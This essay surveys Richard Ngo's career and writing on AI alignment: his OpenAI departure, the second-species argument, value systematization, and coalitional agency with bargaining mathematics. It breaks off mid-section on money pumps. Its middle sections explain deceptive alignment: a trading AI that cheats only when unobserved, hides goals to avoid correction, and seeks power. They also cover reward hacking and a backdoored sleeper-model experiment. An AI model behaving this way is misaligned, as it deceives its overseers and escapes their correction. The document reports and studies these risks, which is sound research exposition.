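# Richard Ngo's essays and fiction on distributed power and AI since leaving OpenAI

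## Who is Richard Ngo, and what has he written since leaving OpenAI?

Richard Ngo is an independent researcher and writer on artificial intelligence. He worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, from 2018 to 2020 and at OpenAI from 2021 to November 2024. Before he left OpenAI, people in the field knew him mainly for essays on why very capable AI systems might develop goals that nobody intended, and for a reading course that introduced newcomers to that problem. Since then he has written about whether a mind is really a coalition of smaller minds, how movements and elites gain and misuse power, and what the people who set out to make AI safe have achieved. He has also published a book of science fiction stories.

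### The field he writes about

Most of Ngo's writing relates to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Capabilities research makes them more capable, whatever their goals. AI governance, which was Ngo's job at OpenAI, deals with the laws, institutions and company policies that shape who builds AI and under what limits.

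The line between alignment and capabilities research is blurry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, raters compare several of a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers who cared about alignment did much of the early work on RLHF, but it also made chatbots far more pleasant to use. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Rob Wiblin introduced the lectures by Christiano (2026), naming Paul Christiano as one of the inventors of RLHF and calling it a key technique behind ChatGPT. Ngo's retrospective essays of 2026 are largely about cases like RLHF.

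Much of the argument over these questions happens in public, on a few websites. LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009, is a forum for long posts on reasoning, philosophy and AI, where readers vote and comment on posts. The rationalist community grew up around it. Its members try to think more accurately, using probability theory and psychology, and they worried about AGI years before most academics did. Effective altruism is a related movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and whose donors have paid for a large part of the work on AI safety. Many people belong to both. Ngo joined effective altruism more than a decade ago and, by his own account, has since disengaged. He still posts on LessWrong, often to disagree with people there.

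### DeepMind and OpenAI

Ngo went to school in New Zealand and earned a degree in computer science and philosophy at Oxford between 2014 and 2017, according to his profile on The Org, a site that tracks company staff. In the summer of 2018 he interned in AI safety at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that studied long-term risks. He then worked at DeepMind as a research engineer from October 2018 until September 2020.

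In *What just happened?*, Ngo (2026) recalls a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team by Jan Leike, who later co-led a safety team at OpenAI. Leike argued for timelines of about six years. Ngo had the impression that almost nobody else at DeepMind had any sympathy for this view, apart from Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

Before OpenAI, Ngo also worked on a doctorate at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning. According to an Effective Altruism Forum notice titled *I'm interviewing prolific AI safety researcher Richard Ngo*, he was studying how far the development of AI resembles the biological and cultural evolution of human intelligence. So he was already comparing minds and cultures, which he does much more in the essays he wrote after 2024.

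Ngo joined OpenAI in September 2021. By the following March, when Filan (2022) interviewed him in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an episode of a podcast on alignment research, he was working on governance and forecasting. Filan also credited him with designing the reading course AGI Safety Fundamentals. In *Dreamers and Doomers*, an episode of the Manifold podcast, the physicist Steve Hsu also placed Ngo on a governance team at OpenAI, one that forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The first 39 minutes of the episode cover Ngo's career, with about five minutes on DeepMind and large language models and roughly half an hour on his time as what Hsu's chapter list calls an "OpenAI Futurist".

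These dates affect how much weight to give his later testimony. Ngo has written at length about OpenAI's early years, including the scaling up of GPT-3 and Christiano's work there, which began in 2017. But he has first-hand knowledge only from the autumn of 2021. His account of the earlier years draws on published books, old forum posts and what colleagues told him, and it often uses phrases like "my understanding is".

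### The resignation

Ngo announced his departure from OpenAI in November 2024, in a message on the company's internal Slack that he also shared on Twitter. Miles Brundage, his boss and OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, had left three weeks earlier. "There was no single main driver of my decision," Ngo wrote in the message, which Data Center Dynamics quoted, but he gave two considerations that had influenced it.

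The first was that he still had "a lot of unanswered questions" about what had happened over the previous twelve months. Because of them, he was less able to trust that his work at OpenAI would do the world good in the long run. He did not say which events he meant. Those twelve months had begun with the board dismissing Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Altman returned after a brief power struggle, and a run of senior departures followed.

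His second consideration was OpenAI's mission, which he described as making AGI go well. He thought the "making AGI" part was well on track, but he and others had gradually realised how much harder it was to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, especially to preventing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its whole future. He also warned that AGI is such a large prospect that thinking about it tends to make people more biased, more tribal and more prone to rationalise. In hindsight, much of what he wrote next seems to develop that warning.

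Ngo's tone was friendly. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* put the loss of trust in its subheading, but also reported that he had "really enjoyed" his time there and that his concerns were not his only reason for leaving. He planned to do "mostly-independent" research on governance and alignment, and ended by saying he hoped his colleagues would handle the rising stakes with integrity. In the passages the two outlets quoted, he did not accuse any executive by name, describe a specific safety failure or broken promise, or urge anyone else to leave.

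Less than two years later, in September 2026, Ngo gave a very different account. After Christiano announced that he was joining OpenAI's board, Ngo wrote that fear of antagonising OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions at the company. He said he had often made excuses for behaviour that contradicted the company's stated goal. He also claimed that when the board tried to remove Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed to bring him back because they were afraid of losing their influence. Many people, he claimed, had kept quiet about misconduct for fear of the company's non-disparagement agreements. In the same statement, he gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared office for AI safety organisations.

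The fear that Ngo described in 2026 may explain why his 2024 message was mild, and he gives some support for this himself. In *What just happened?* he reports finding that he had once strongly downvoted a post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of whether the community should challenge AGI companies. He thinks he did so because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. But he wrote the later account from memory, when he was in open dispute with the company and his views had had time to harden. Most of the details that would settle the question, such as who said what and when, have yet to appear, though Ngo has promised a retrospective on the power dynamics at OpenAI during his years there.

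### What he has published

Ngo publishes mainly on LessWrong and also runs a free Substack newsletter, *Mind the Future*. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter lists it as infrequent, with 11 issues. The list below starts a little before he resigned, because the later essays build on two pieces from the summer of 2024.

- **Mid-2024, LessWrong.** *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, on how the AI safety community looks to people outside it, and *Coalitional agency*, a first sketch of his theory of agents.
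- **Early 2025, LessWrong.** *Power Lies Trembling*, a review of three books; *Towards a Scale-Free Theory of Intelligent Agency*, a longer statement of the theory; and *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*.
- **24 April 2025, LessWrong.** A comment in which Ngo set out "fractal empowerment", his sketch of a good relation between stronger and weaker agents.
- **25 April 2025, The Trajectory.** A podcast interview on posthuman futures, which Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of richard ngo* lists under the title *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures*.
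- **12 December 2025, Encour Press.** The story collection *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*.
- **2026, LessWrong.** *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, the first part of a series on the record of the alignment community.
- **By 24 August 2026, LessWrong.** *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, the second part.
- **By 22 September 2026, LessWrong.** Two shorter posts, *Explaining Knightianism on one foot* and *Higher education as class commitment*, and a draft reading list called *Understanding Intelligent Agency*.

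Ngo's 2026 series is unfinished. Besides the posts on OpenAI, he plans a final one on four current strategies that he expects to repeat old mistakes. These include trying to make the US government take AGI much more seriously and trusting Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, too much. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply on LessWrong, quotes the passage from the first part in which he announces this post.

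Ngo's book *The Gentle Romance* (2025) is 224 pages long, according to the bookseller's entry. In his *Book Announcement* (2025), Ngo writes that it contains 22 stories, most of them revised from versions he had posted online and three of them new. He describes their common theme as the struggle to hold on to one's identity through radical technological change. The title story, which is still available online, follows a man from his first AI assistant into full virtual reality.

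### What kind of writing it is

Since 2024, Ngo has produced essays, talks, interviews, forum comments and fiction. He has run no experiments for this work and put little or none of it through peer review. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a technical paper he co-wrote and which Transformer highlighted when he resigned, dates from before he left. On LessWrong, commenters do the checking. Some are leading researchers and some of their objections are very good, but authors don't have to answer objections before they post.

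He works this way on purpose. In a comment from around the spring of 2025, arguing with another forum writer, Wei Dai, about the value of careful philosophy, Ngo attributed his productivity to being less careful than other people. He wrote that he is willing to put forward ideas that are "half-formed and non-rigorous", iterate, and eventually arrive at better ones. He thinks bloggers have created a lot of value by being less careful than academic norms would allow. That seems a fair defence of brainstorming, but it works less well for the many factual claims about living people in his 2026 essays, because a half-formed claim can do damage before a better one replaces it.

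Ngo also revises his texts after publishing them. When a reader objected to a passage on how two agents with different goals might merge into one, he admitted that his phrasing had been lazy. He rewrote a section on the same problem and left both versions in the comments. In the old version, a coin toss was the best deal open to the two agents. In the new one, he pointed out that an agent of the standard kind cannot prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, and that the loser would have a strong reason to back out. The change was substantive, and a critic who had only the old version could easily end up disputing an argument that Ngo has dropped.

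A surprising amount of Ngo's important writing is in short or informal formats. He keeps a running thread on LessWrong, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, for remarks too short or too rough for their own post, and used it to give his account of a job offer that a research organisation withdrew in 2026. Fractal empowerment, the nearest thing he has to a positive political programme, began as his reply to an email.

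In 2026, Ngo told a critic that he had come to agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means to be an agent, relatively recently and lacked the track record of its established researchers. He said people should not defer much to his intuitions about the field, but he did want them to take his arguments from the history of science seriously.

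## What did Ngo argue about the alignment problem before he left?

In his early work, Ngo argued that ordinary training methods could give AI systems goals that nobody intended. These systems might hide their goals while people were checking on them, and eventually take control from humanity. He made the general case in a 2020 report. In a 2022 paper, he and two co-authors applied it to the way companies train language models. In a 2023 essay, he tried to explain how an AI's many small goals could turn into a few very ambitious ones.

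### The second species argument

Ngo posted *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research, in the month he left DeepMind. He thought the early arguments about AGI didn't fit modern machine learning well and the newer ones were short and scattered.

Ngo argues that humans control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. If people build AIs that are better at both and have different goals, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He breaks this argument into four premises.

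Ngo's first claim is that people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves. He uses "intelligence" to mean general cognitive skills that carry over to new tasks. Nobody can train an AI on millions of past attempts at running a company, for example, so an AI chief executive would have to use skills it learned elsewhere. Once an AI reaches human level, developers can copy it, make it larger than any brain and modify it directly. The copies can also learn from each other, much as humans do through culture. Ngo thought standard arguments about AI safety had ignored how much humans owe to culture.

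His second premise is that these AIs will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals. Many earlier writers had modelled such an agent as an expected utility maximiser, which always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Ngo found this unhelpful because almost any behaviour maximises some scale or other, so the label tells you very little about what an AI will do. He proposed six traits instead, each of which comes in degrees:

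- awareness of itself as part of the world
- planning
- choosing plans by their consequences
- caring about effects that are far away or far in the future
- internal coherence
- flexibility when circumstances change

An AI could be very intelligent and still lack most of these. Ngo could imagine a language model with no goals of its own that answers questions no human can. He thought agency would appear only if training selected for it. But he expected economic pressure to select for it, since an AI that can work out for itself how to do a broad job is more useful than one that can't.

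Even an agent with goals might keep them small. When a reader brought up the thought experiment of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, Ngo replied that someone who wants a coffee could order ten, to make it more likely that at least one arrives. People rarely do this, and saving money isn't always the reason. They think of the goal as "get a coffee", within the usual limits. Ngo was unsure whether AIs would think about their goals the same way. This possibility seems like a serious problem for the second premise, because an AI that drops a goal when circumstances get strange has little reason to take over the world for it.

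The third premise is that these AIs' goals will be misaligned by default, because human desires are complex, people often can't recognise good behaviour, and it is hard to create training data that separates the intended goal from others that would lead to the same behaviour. The fourth premise is that misaligned AGIs would gain control of humanity's future through superior intelligence, technology and coordination. Ngo thought this depended on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what AIs are doing, how tightly people restrict AIs, and how well people cooperate with each other.

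In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo ranked his confidence in the premises, each time assuming that the earlier ones were true. He was most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second:

P(1) ≥ P(4 | 1, 2, 3) ≥ P(3 | 1, 2) ≥ P(2 | 1)

The probability that all four premises are true is the product of these terms, so it can be quite low even if each premise looks likely. He didn't give any figures, but made-up values of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% would give about 30%.

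Ngo also admitted that his arguments about AGI goals might rely too much on treating AIs like people, though he saw no clear way to avoid this. He still thought the risk deserved serious effort, and borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if a message from space said that aliens would land within the next century, humanity should prepare even if it doubted the message. But he wrote that if the probability of catastrophe were much less than 1%, the field's concepts were probably confused and needed fixing first.

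He was similarly uncertain in his written conversations with Yudkowsky, which Filan asked him about in March 2022. Ngo told Yudkowsky that he wasn't confident in any particular way of aligning an AGI. He thought the problem's difficulty could fall anywhere in a broad range, and that evidence from the previous decade made it look easier on some of the most important variables.

### From reward hacking to power-seeking

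*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) made the argument more specific by assuming a particular way of building AGI. In this scenario, developers pretrain a single large model to predict huge amounts of data, fine-tune it with RLHF on a wide range of computer tasks, and then deploy it. A revised version of the paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, in 2024, so some of its evidence is newer than the original argument.

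Several examples from different sections of the paper fit together into one story. Suppose a firm trains an AI to make money on the stock market and to be honest.

The problem starts with reward hacking, in which an AI gets high reward by exploiting a gap between what the reward measures and what the designers want. In one experiment that Ngo and colleagues cite, researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, and the human raters rewarded it. The trading AI might find that it earns more through illegal manipulation, such as placing fake orders to move the price. If its supervisors only look at profits and a few summaries, they will reward this too.

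At first, supervisors can catch crude tricks and penalise them. This gets harder once the AI has situational awareness, meaning it can use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when choosing what to do. For example, it might know that it is a machine learning system and know what its supervisors check. The trading AI could then trade honestly most of the time and manipulate prices only when it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalties might teach it to stop cheating or teach it which kinds of cheating go unnoticed, and the supervisors would see fewer violations in both cases.

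Ngo and colleagues then turn from bad behaviour learned in training to goals that the AI carries into new situations. They count an AI as having internally represented goals if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. These goals can generalise wrongly. They cite a toy environment, built by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Training had more boxes than keys, so collecting keys always made sense. When the researchers tested the agent with more keys than boxes, it skilfully went on collecting keys it had no use for.

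A more capable AI doesn't necessarily do better here. Suppose an agent plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. If the scores are wrong, better predictions make the agent more effective at getting the wrong results. Ngo and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary incompetence, where more capability usually helps.

Ngo and his co-authors expect AIs to be more likely to learn goals that are consistently correlated with reward, which may include the intended goal but also include others. If raters often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, an AI could learn to be as convincing as possible. It could also learn to care about the recorded reward itself, or about something that tends to accompany reward, like acquiring resources. For example, if making money and gaining resources lead to high reward in almost every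 trading task, an AI might learn "make as much money as possible" as a goal in its own right.

The AI may have learned to value honesty as well. But if its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a strong desire for money will push it to look for strategies that it considers honest but we don't. For example, it might say only true things but arrange them to mislead investors. When developers close one loophole, the AI moves on to the next, which Yudkowsky calls the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

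The last step goes from misaligned goals to seeking power. An AI with the goal of making money for years to come has reasons to acquire resources, influence people and stop anyone from changing its goals. This is Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal. Ngo and colleagues cite a formal version by Turner and colleagues, who define the power of a situation as its average value across a wide range of reward functions. They prove that the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to move towards high-power situations. But training doesn't choose goals at random, so the theorem alone doesn't establish which goals an actual AI will have.

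An AI that understands its own training also has a reason to behave well for the time being, because high reward makes people more likely to trust and deploy it and less likely to change it. Behaving well mainly for such reasons is called deceptive alignment. Suppose the trading AI gains one unit of what it wants each time it manipulates the market, training would remove this goal after k manipulations, and the AI expects n chances to manipulate the market after deployment. It gets k units if it cheats openly in training, or n units later if it waits. An AI that only thinks about the next trade will cheat, and training will correct it. One that plans far ahead will wait whenever n is greater than k.

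This reasoning only works if the AI can tell when training is over, and if good behaviour protects its goals from change. The authors think both are plausible. They also sketch how misaligned AGIs could gain control, for example by taking over more and more decisions as trusted assistants or by designing new weapons, but say they can't predict the details.

### How much of this has evidence behind it?

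There was good evidence for reward hacking from the start. Besides the claw, Ngo and colleagues cite language models whose text scored very highly on a reward function learned from human judgements, but which human raters thought was bad. Other researchers found that models trained with RLHF tend to give answers that match a user's stated views, whether or not those views are true.

The evidence for situational awareness improved a lot while Ngo and his colleagues were revising the paper. In 2022, Perez and colleagues had asked models about their own design and training, with inconclusive results. When Ngo's team put the same questions to a March 2023 version of GPT-4, without giving it examples first, it answered 85% correctly. GPT-4 also judged with 100% accuracy whether news articles could have been part of its pretraining data. When the team removed all explicit dates, it could still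 use other clues, such as a person having a different job than they had before the data ended.

These results support the prediction that models would learn facts about themselves and use them when asked. They don't show that a model uses such facts unprompted to decide when to misbehave. The news test also measured a slightly different ability from the one deceptive alignment requires, because GPT-4 recognised text from after its pretraining, while a deceptive model would have to recognise that it had moved from training to deployment.

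The paper's most direct evidence on deception comes from a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues. They trained language models to behave well in training and badly in deployment, with the date as the signal. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This is worrying because it suggests that standard methods might not remove deception once it exists. But the researchers put the deception there themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how likely it is to appear on its own.

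Evidence for power-seeking was weaker. Perez and colleagues found that larger models, and models with more RLHF training, more often gave answers expressing a desire to acquire resources and avoid changes to their goals. Giving such answers is very different from planning to do these things, though. Pan and colleagues provided more direct evidence by studying actions in text-based games, where the models fine-tuned to maximise the game's reward took the most power-seeking actions.

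None of these experiments shows the whole sequence in one system, with ordinary training producing a broad misaligned goal and the model then hiding it to gain power later. They all date from early 2024 or before, so they can't settle how newer models behave. The early predictions about reward hacking and self-knowledge held up well over that period, but the claims about long-term goals still relied mostly on argument.

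### Why goals might become simpler

The hardest step to justify, and the one that worried Ngo in 2020, is explaining why an AI trained on limited tasks would come to have enormous ambitions. In *Value systematization* (2023), he proposed the mechanism he found most plausible, which is that an agent systematizes its values by learning to see them as examples or special cases of simpler and broader values.

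Ngo explains the idea by comparing values with beliefs. Physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, a simple theory that also works where Newton's fails. He thinks something similar happens when people become utilitarians. They start with roughly the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about maximising welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake might decide it matters only when it improves welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful.

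When an agent changes its values, it has to trade off simplicity against what Ngo calls conservatism, the preference for keeping the values it already has. Unlike a scientific theory, which has to fit the data, a new set of values only has to be acceptable to the agent that adopts it. Utilitarians accept some very counterintuitive conclusions for the sake of simplicity, but most people don't want to go that far.

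A more intelligent agent might simplify its values for several reasons. It understands the world through more general concepts that can cover many of its older values at once. It also faces more situations in which those values conflict or don't determine what to do. Training also favours simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency because it helps models generalise.

Ngo expects AGIs to start with a mixture of values that people would mostly accept. These might include good values like obedience and honesty, alongside curiosity, a desire for more tools and a habit of stockpiling resources. Seizing power would conflict with too many of these values. The danger is that the AI later combines its curiosity and its desires for tools and resources into a single value, "gaining power over the world", and its better values lose their influence. But combining values in this way,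 called systematization, can also help, because obedience and human morality could combine into doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions.

In the extreme case, one very simple goal absorbs all the others. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to make as many copies as possible of some tiny molecular shape, or "squiggle". Ngo gives two reasons to doubt this would happen. First, the AI's earlier versions would find the goal alien, and would try to avoid such a radical change if they were anywhere near as conservative as humans. He expects early AGIs to be even more conservative than humans, because artificial networks have more capacity and more data than brains and so have less need to simplify. Second, how simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already has. For an AI that thinks in terms of power, intelligence and human flourishing, maximising one of these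 might be about as simple as maximising squiggles.

Goals can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose the trading AI starts out wanting resources in general, but money is the only resource in its training environment. Wanting money would then earn just as much reward, and if that goal is simpler, it might replace the broader one. The same process could also work against deceptive alignment. If an AI always behaves well in training and its hidden goal hardly ever affects what it does, training might replace that goal with a direct desire to behave well. Ngo had therefore found a possible weakness in an important part of the 2022 argument, the claim that deceptive behaviour protects an AI's goals.

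One commenter objected that an agent has no reason to swap its values for a simpler summary of them. If you care about Alice and Bob, you might help the economy because that helps them, but you would still be doing it for them. The summary would just be a useful shortcut. The commenter also pointed out that people mostly systematize their values by consciously doing moral philosophy, which is very different from how neural networks learn.

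Ngo replied that the original values are often too vague to keep. Two moral rules may conflict, with no procedure for choosing between them, and it may not even be clear what counts as lying. Once an agent finds a broader principle that settles such cases, its understanding of the old rules changes. He agreed that an agent with a perfect model of the world could keep caring about Alice and Bob in the original way, but he thinks his explanation still applies to real agents because their models are imperfect.

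This seems right for values like honesty or fairness, which are unclear in borderline cases. It is less convincing for precise goals, and it doesn't show that power would win out over kinder principles. The human evidence is also fairly narrow. As Ngo notes, people rarely feel an urge to systematize their taste in food, and even in morality the habit may be strongest among educated Westerners. He readily agreed that the idea was very speculative.

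### What the early work leaves out

In these texts, Ngo mostly describes a conflict between AI and people in general. The 2022 paper is about one model and its human supervisors, and a goal counts as aligned if it matches "widespread human preferences about AI behavior". Conflict between people over what an AI should do hardly comes up, although Ngo and colleagues briefly discuss the danger of companies and countries racing to build AGI.

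In the 2020 report, Ngo considered whether many copies or specialised AIs could act together as one agent, and noted that competition between them in training might make the group less coherent. He pointed out that humanity took over the world without any overall plan, as many individuals each tried to gain a little more influence. By 2023, he was sympathetic to the idea that an AI's motivations come in separate parts that negotiate with each other. He warned in *Value systematization* that some parts might form coalitions and leave others with almost no power. He later based his theory of coalitional agency on such coalitions.

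His early view of human power differs more from what he wrote later. In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, he mentioned that AI might concentrate economic power among fewer people. But he was inclined to give such arguments little weight until someone had explored them far more thoroughly, and he thought AI takeover had received much more scrutiny.

The report, the paper and the essay don't discuss the alignment community's own conduct. Ngo did talk about the alignment research community with Filan in 2022, but these three texts present researchers mainly as the people who might solve the problem. For example, Ngo and his co-authors argued that RLHF could teach AIs to deceive their supervisors, and also described it as a starting point for better safety methods. They didn't ask whether the safety researchers who developed it had helped companies build AGI sooner, which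 became one of Ngo's main concerns in 2026.

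## What is coalitional agency, and does the theory hold?

Coalitional agency is Ngo's proposal that an intelligent agent is a set of subagents, each with its own goals, bound together by a procedure for making decisions. Those subagents can have subagents of their own. He wants the theory to be scale-free, meaning it would describe the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company and a country in the same terms. So far he has a hypothesis, some promising tools from economics and machine learning, and a co-written paper whose proofs cover a much simpler kind of coalition than the one he proposes.

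### Why a coalition?

Ngo introduced the idea in *Coalitional agency* in mid-2024. He had already argued that an AI might resist systematizing its values into a single very simple goal. But it can't freeze its goals either, because the concepts it thinks in will change. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who cares most about getting his soul into heaven. If he stops believing in souls and heaven, he can keep this goal only by acting on more and more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists. It makes more sense to drop or adapt the goal.

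Ngo treats this tension between keeping goals and simplifying them as a negotiation, and makes three assumptions about it:

- An agent's goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals simpler, and this one has to bargain with the others.
- Outside incentives don't dictate what the agent does, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

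If this is right, a fairly dumb subagent can keep its influence over much smarter ones because it locked that influence in early. Ngo says his childhood goals still influence him this way. He hopes AIs will treat humans similarly, since honouring old bargains gets easier as an agent becomes more capable, though he also warns against wishful thinking about this.

Ngo doubts parts of this himself. He finds it plausible that a broad worldview inside an AI could understand its situation, but much less plausible that a small, low-level goal could. An AI may also have no say in how training changes it, although he thinks it could gain some by choosing its own training data, steering what it explores or persuading people. Finally, he worries that a mind has no equivalent of a court to make subagents keep their promises, and that an early subagent is often not smart enough to predict whether a later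 one will. He tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has little reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He hoped to find out whether agents would converge on this kind of self-loyalty.

### The standard way to merge agents

Ngo's longer essay of March 2025 starts from the standard theory of rational choice, expected utility maximisation, which he had already found unhelpful as a model of AIs in 2020. If each outcome oᵢ has probability pᵢ and utility u(oᵢ), the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility:

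EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent chooses this way if its preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions. The agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences don't go round in circles, and they don't jump suddenly when probabilities change slightly. The remaining condition is independence. For any gambles A, B and C, and any probability p above zero:

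A ⪰ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ⪰ pB + (1 − p)C

Here ⪰ means "is at least as good as". If you prefer tea to coffee, you should also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee when the other 70% is the same in both cases.

Many people violate the independence axiom. In an example by Maurice Allais, discussed in the LessWrong essay *On The Independence Axiom*, most people prefer a certain €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million replaced by nothing in both options, so independence requires the same choice each time. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* describes this conflict with seemingly rational preferences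 as the standard objection to treating independence as a requirement of rationality.

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi extended the theory to groups. Suppose every member is an expected utility maximiser, the group is too, and the group agrees with its members whenever they all agree. Harsanyi proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

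U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Two AIs that wanted to merge could bargain over them, but once they agreed, the new agent would maximise only this sum.

### Alice, Bob and the cake

Ngo thinks this makes merged agents far too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and merge with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If Alice gets a share x, the merged agent's utility is

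U = 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x

This keeps rising until x = 1, so Alice gets the whole cake. If the weights favoured Bob even slightly, he would get all of it. With equal weights, the merged agent doesn't care who gets what, and Ngo points out that the tiniest incentive could then persuade it to take everything from one of them.

Multiplying the two utilities instead gives x(1 − x), which is highest when each side gets half. John Nash's theory of bargaining uses a similar product, but first subtracts from each side's utility what that side would get if the talks failed. The product is zero if either side gets nothing, so maximizing it ensures that both get something, which maximizing the sum does not.

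However, much of the sum's harshness comes from the assumption about how Alice and Bob value cake. People usually care less about each extra slice. If their utilities are the square roots of their shares, the merged agent maximises

0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x)

The best split has (1 − x)/x = (0.4/0.6)² = 4/9, so Alice's share is x = 9/13, or about 69%, and Bob gets about 31%. This looks like a reasonable compromise between unequal partners.

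One commenter on Ngo's essay made this point in general terms. Two rational agents would want a merger on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither can do better without the other doing worse. If the frontier is curved, as it is with square roots, every point on it maximises some weighted sum of the two agents' utilities. The agents can bargain over which point they want and then build an ordinary expected utility maximiser that aims for it. They need a coin toss between different maximisers only where the frontier is flat, as in the proportional case.

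Another commenter objected that Ngo hadn't taken the proportional case seriously enough. If Alice values every slice equally, she should accept slightly more than twice as much cake in half of all possible worlds and none in the rest. So the two could agree to give all the cake to whoever is cheaper to supply, and both would expect to gain.

Ngo accepted these points about the idealised case, but replied that the deal fails when conditions are slightly less ideal. Alice and Bob would each want to lie about how cheap they are to supply. If one of them learned they would get no more cake, they would want to leave. An ally of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which might divert Bob's resources to her. Expected utility theory treats these problems as messy details, but Ngo thinks they are hints that the theory is missing something. I think the commenters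 are right about the mathematics of sharing cake, but Ngo's reply moves the argument to honesty and commitment, where his theory has more to offer.

### A cake nobody can cut

Part of the original objection still holds even if Alice and Bob are honest and keep their word. Suppose the cake is indivisible, each gets a utility of 1 from having it and 0 otherwise, and their weights are equal.

| Choice | Expected utility for Alice, Bob | Equal-weighted sum | Product |
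|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets it | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob gets it | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In his 1967 reply to Harsanyi, the economist Peter Diamond argued that a society could reasonably prefer the coin toss, because it gives both people a fair chance. A weighted sum can't represent this preference, because if the group is indifferent between giving the cake to Alice and giving it to Bob, independence requires it to value the toss the same as either outcome. The toss does rank higher if the group uses the product of expected utilities instead.

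In a series of posts on what he calls geometric rationality, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on agent foundations, used similar reasoning to reject independence. His example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston. Then Bob hears about a job in California that he has an 80% chance of getting. He would like California far more than either city, and Alice would like it about as much as Boston. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get the job, because the plan as a whole already favors Bob.

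To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose Alice's utilities are 0.6 for Atlanta and 0.4 for both Boston and California, while Bob's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 1 for California. Without the job, the couple chooses Boston because the product of their utilities is 0.16 there and 0.12 in Atlanta. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Atlanta gives Alice an expected utility of 0.44 and Bob 0.84, a product of about 0.37. Falling back on Boston gives them 0.40 and 0.88, a product of about 0.35, so they now choose Atlanta. Independence forbids this reversal, since both options include the same 80% chance of California.

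You can preserve independence by describing the outcomes in more detail. "Moving to Atlanta after missing out on California" might count as a different outcome from "moving to Atlanta", and one of Garrabrant's readers rewrote the couple's preferences this way. The same method works for Diamond's coin toss. The method is formally valid, but it implicitly adds fairness to the group's utility. If Alice and Bob only care about where they live or who eats the cake, the group now values something that neither of them does, and its utility is no longer a sum of theirs.

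Another reader pointed out that Bob could compensate Alice for moving to Boston, leaving both better off. Garrabrant replied that he was assuming they had no efficient way to do this. That assumption seems reasonable for a marriage or a mind, but less so for two AIs that can trade resources.

### Sticking to the plan

Agents that violate independence risk being exploited through what economists call a money pump. The couple plan to move to Atlanta if the job falls through. Once it does, though, they would choose Boston if they looked only at the options still open, so someone could charge them a penny to switch. With the right series of offers, a trader could take their money again and again and leave them where they started.

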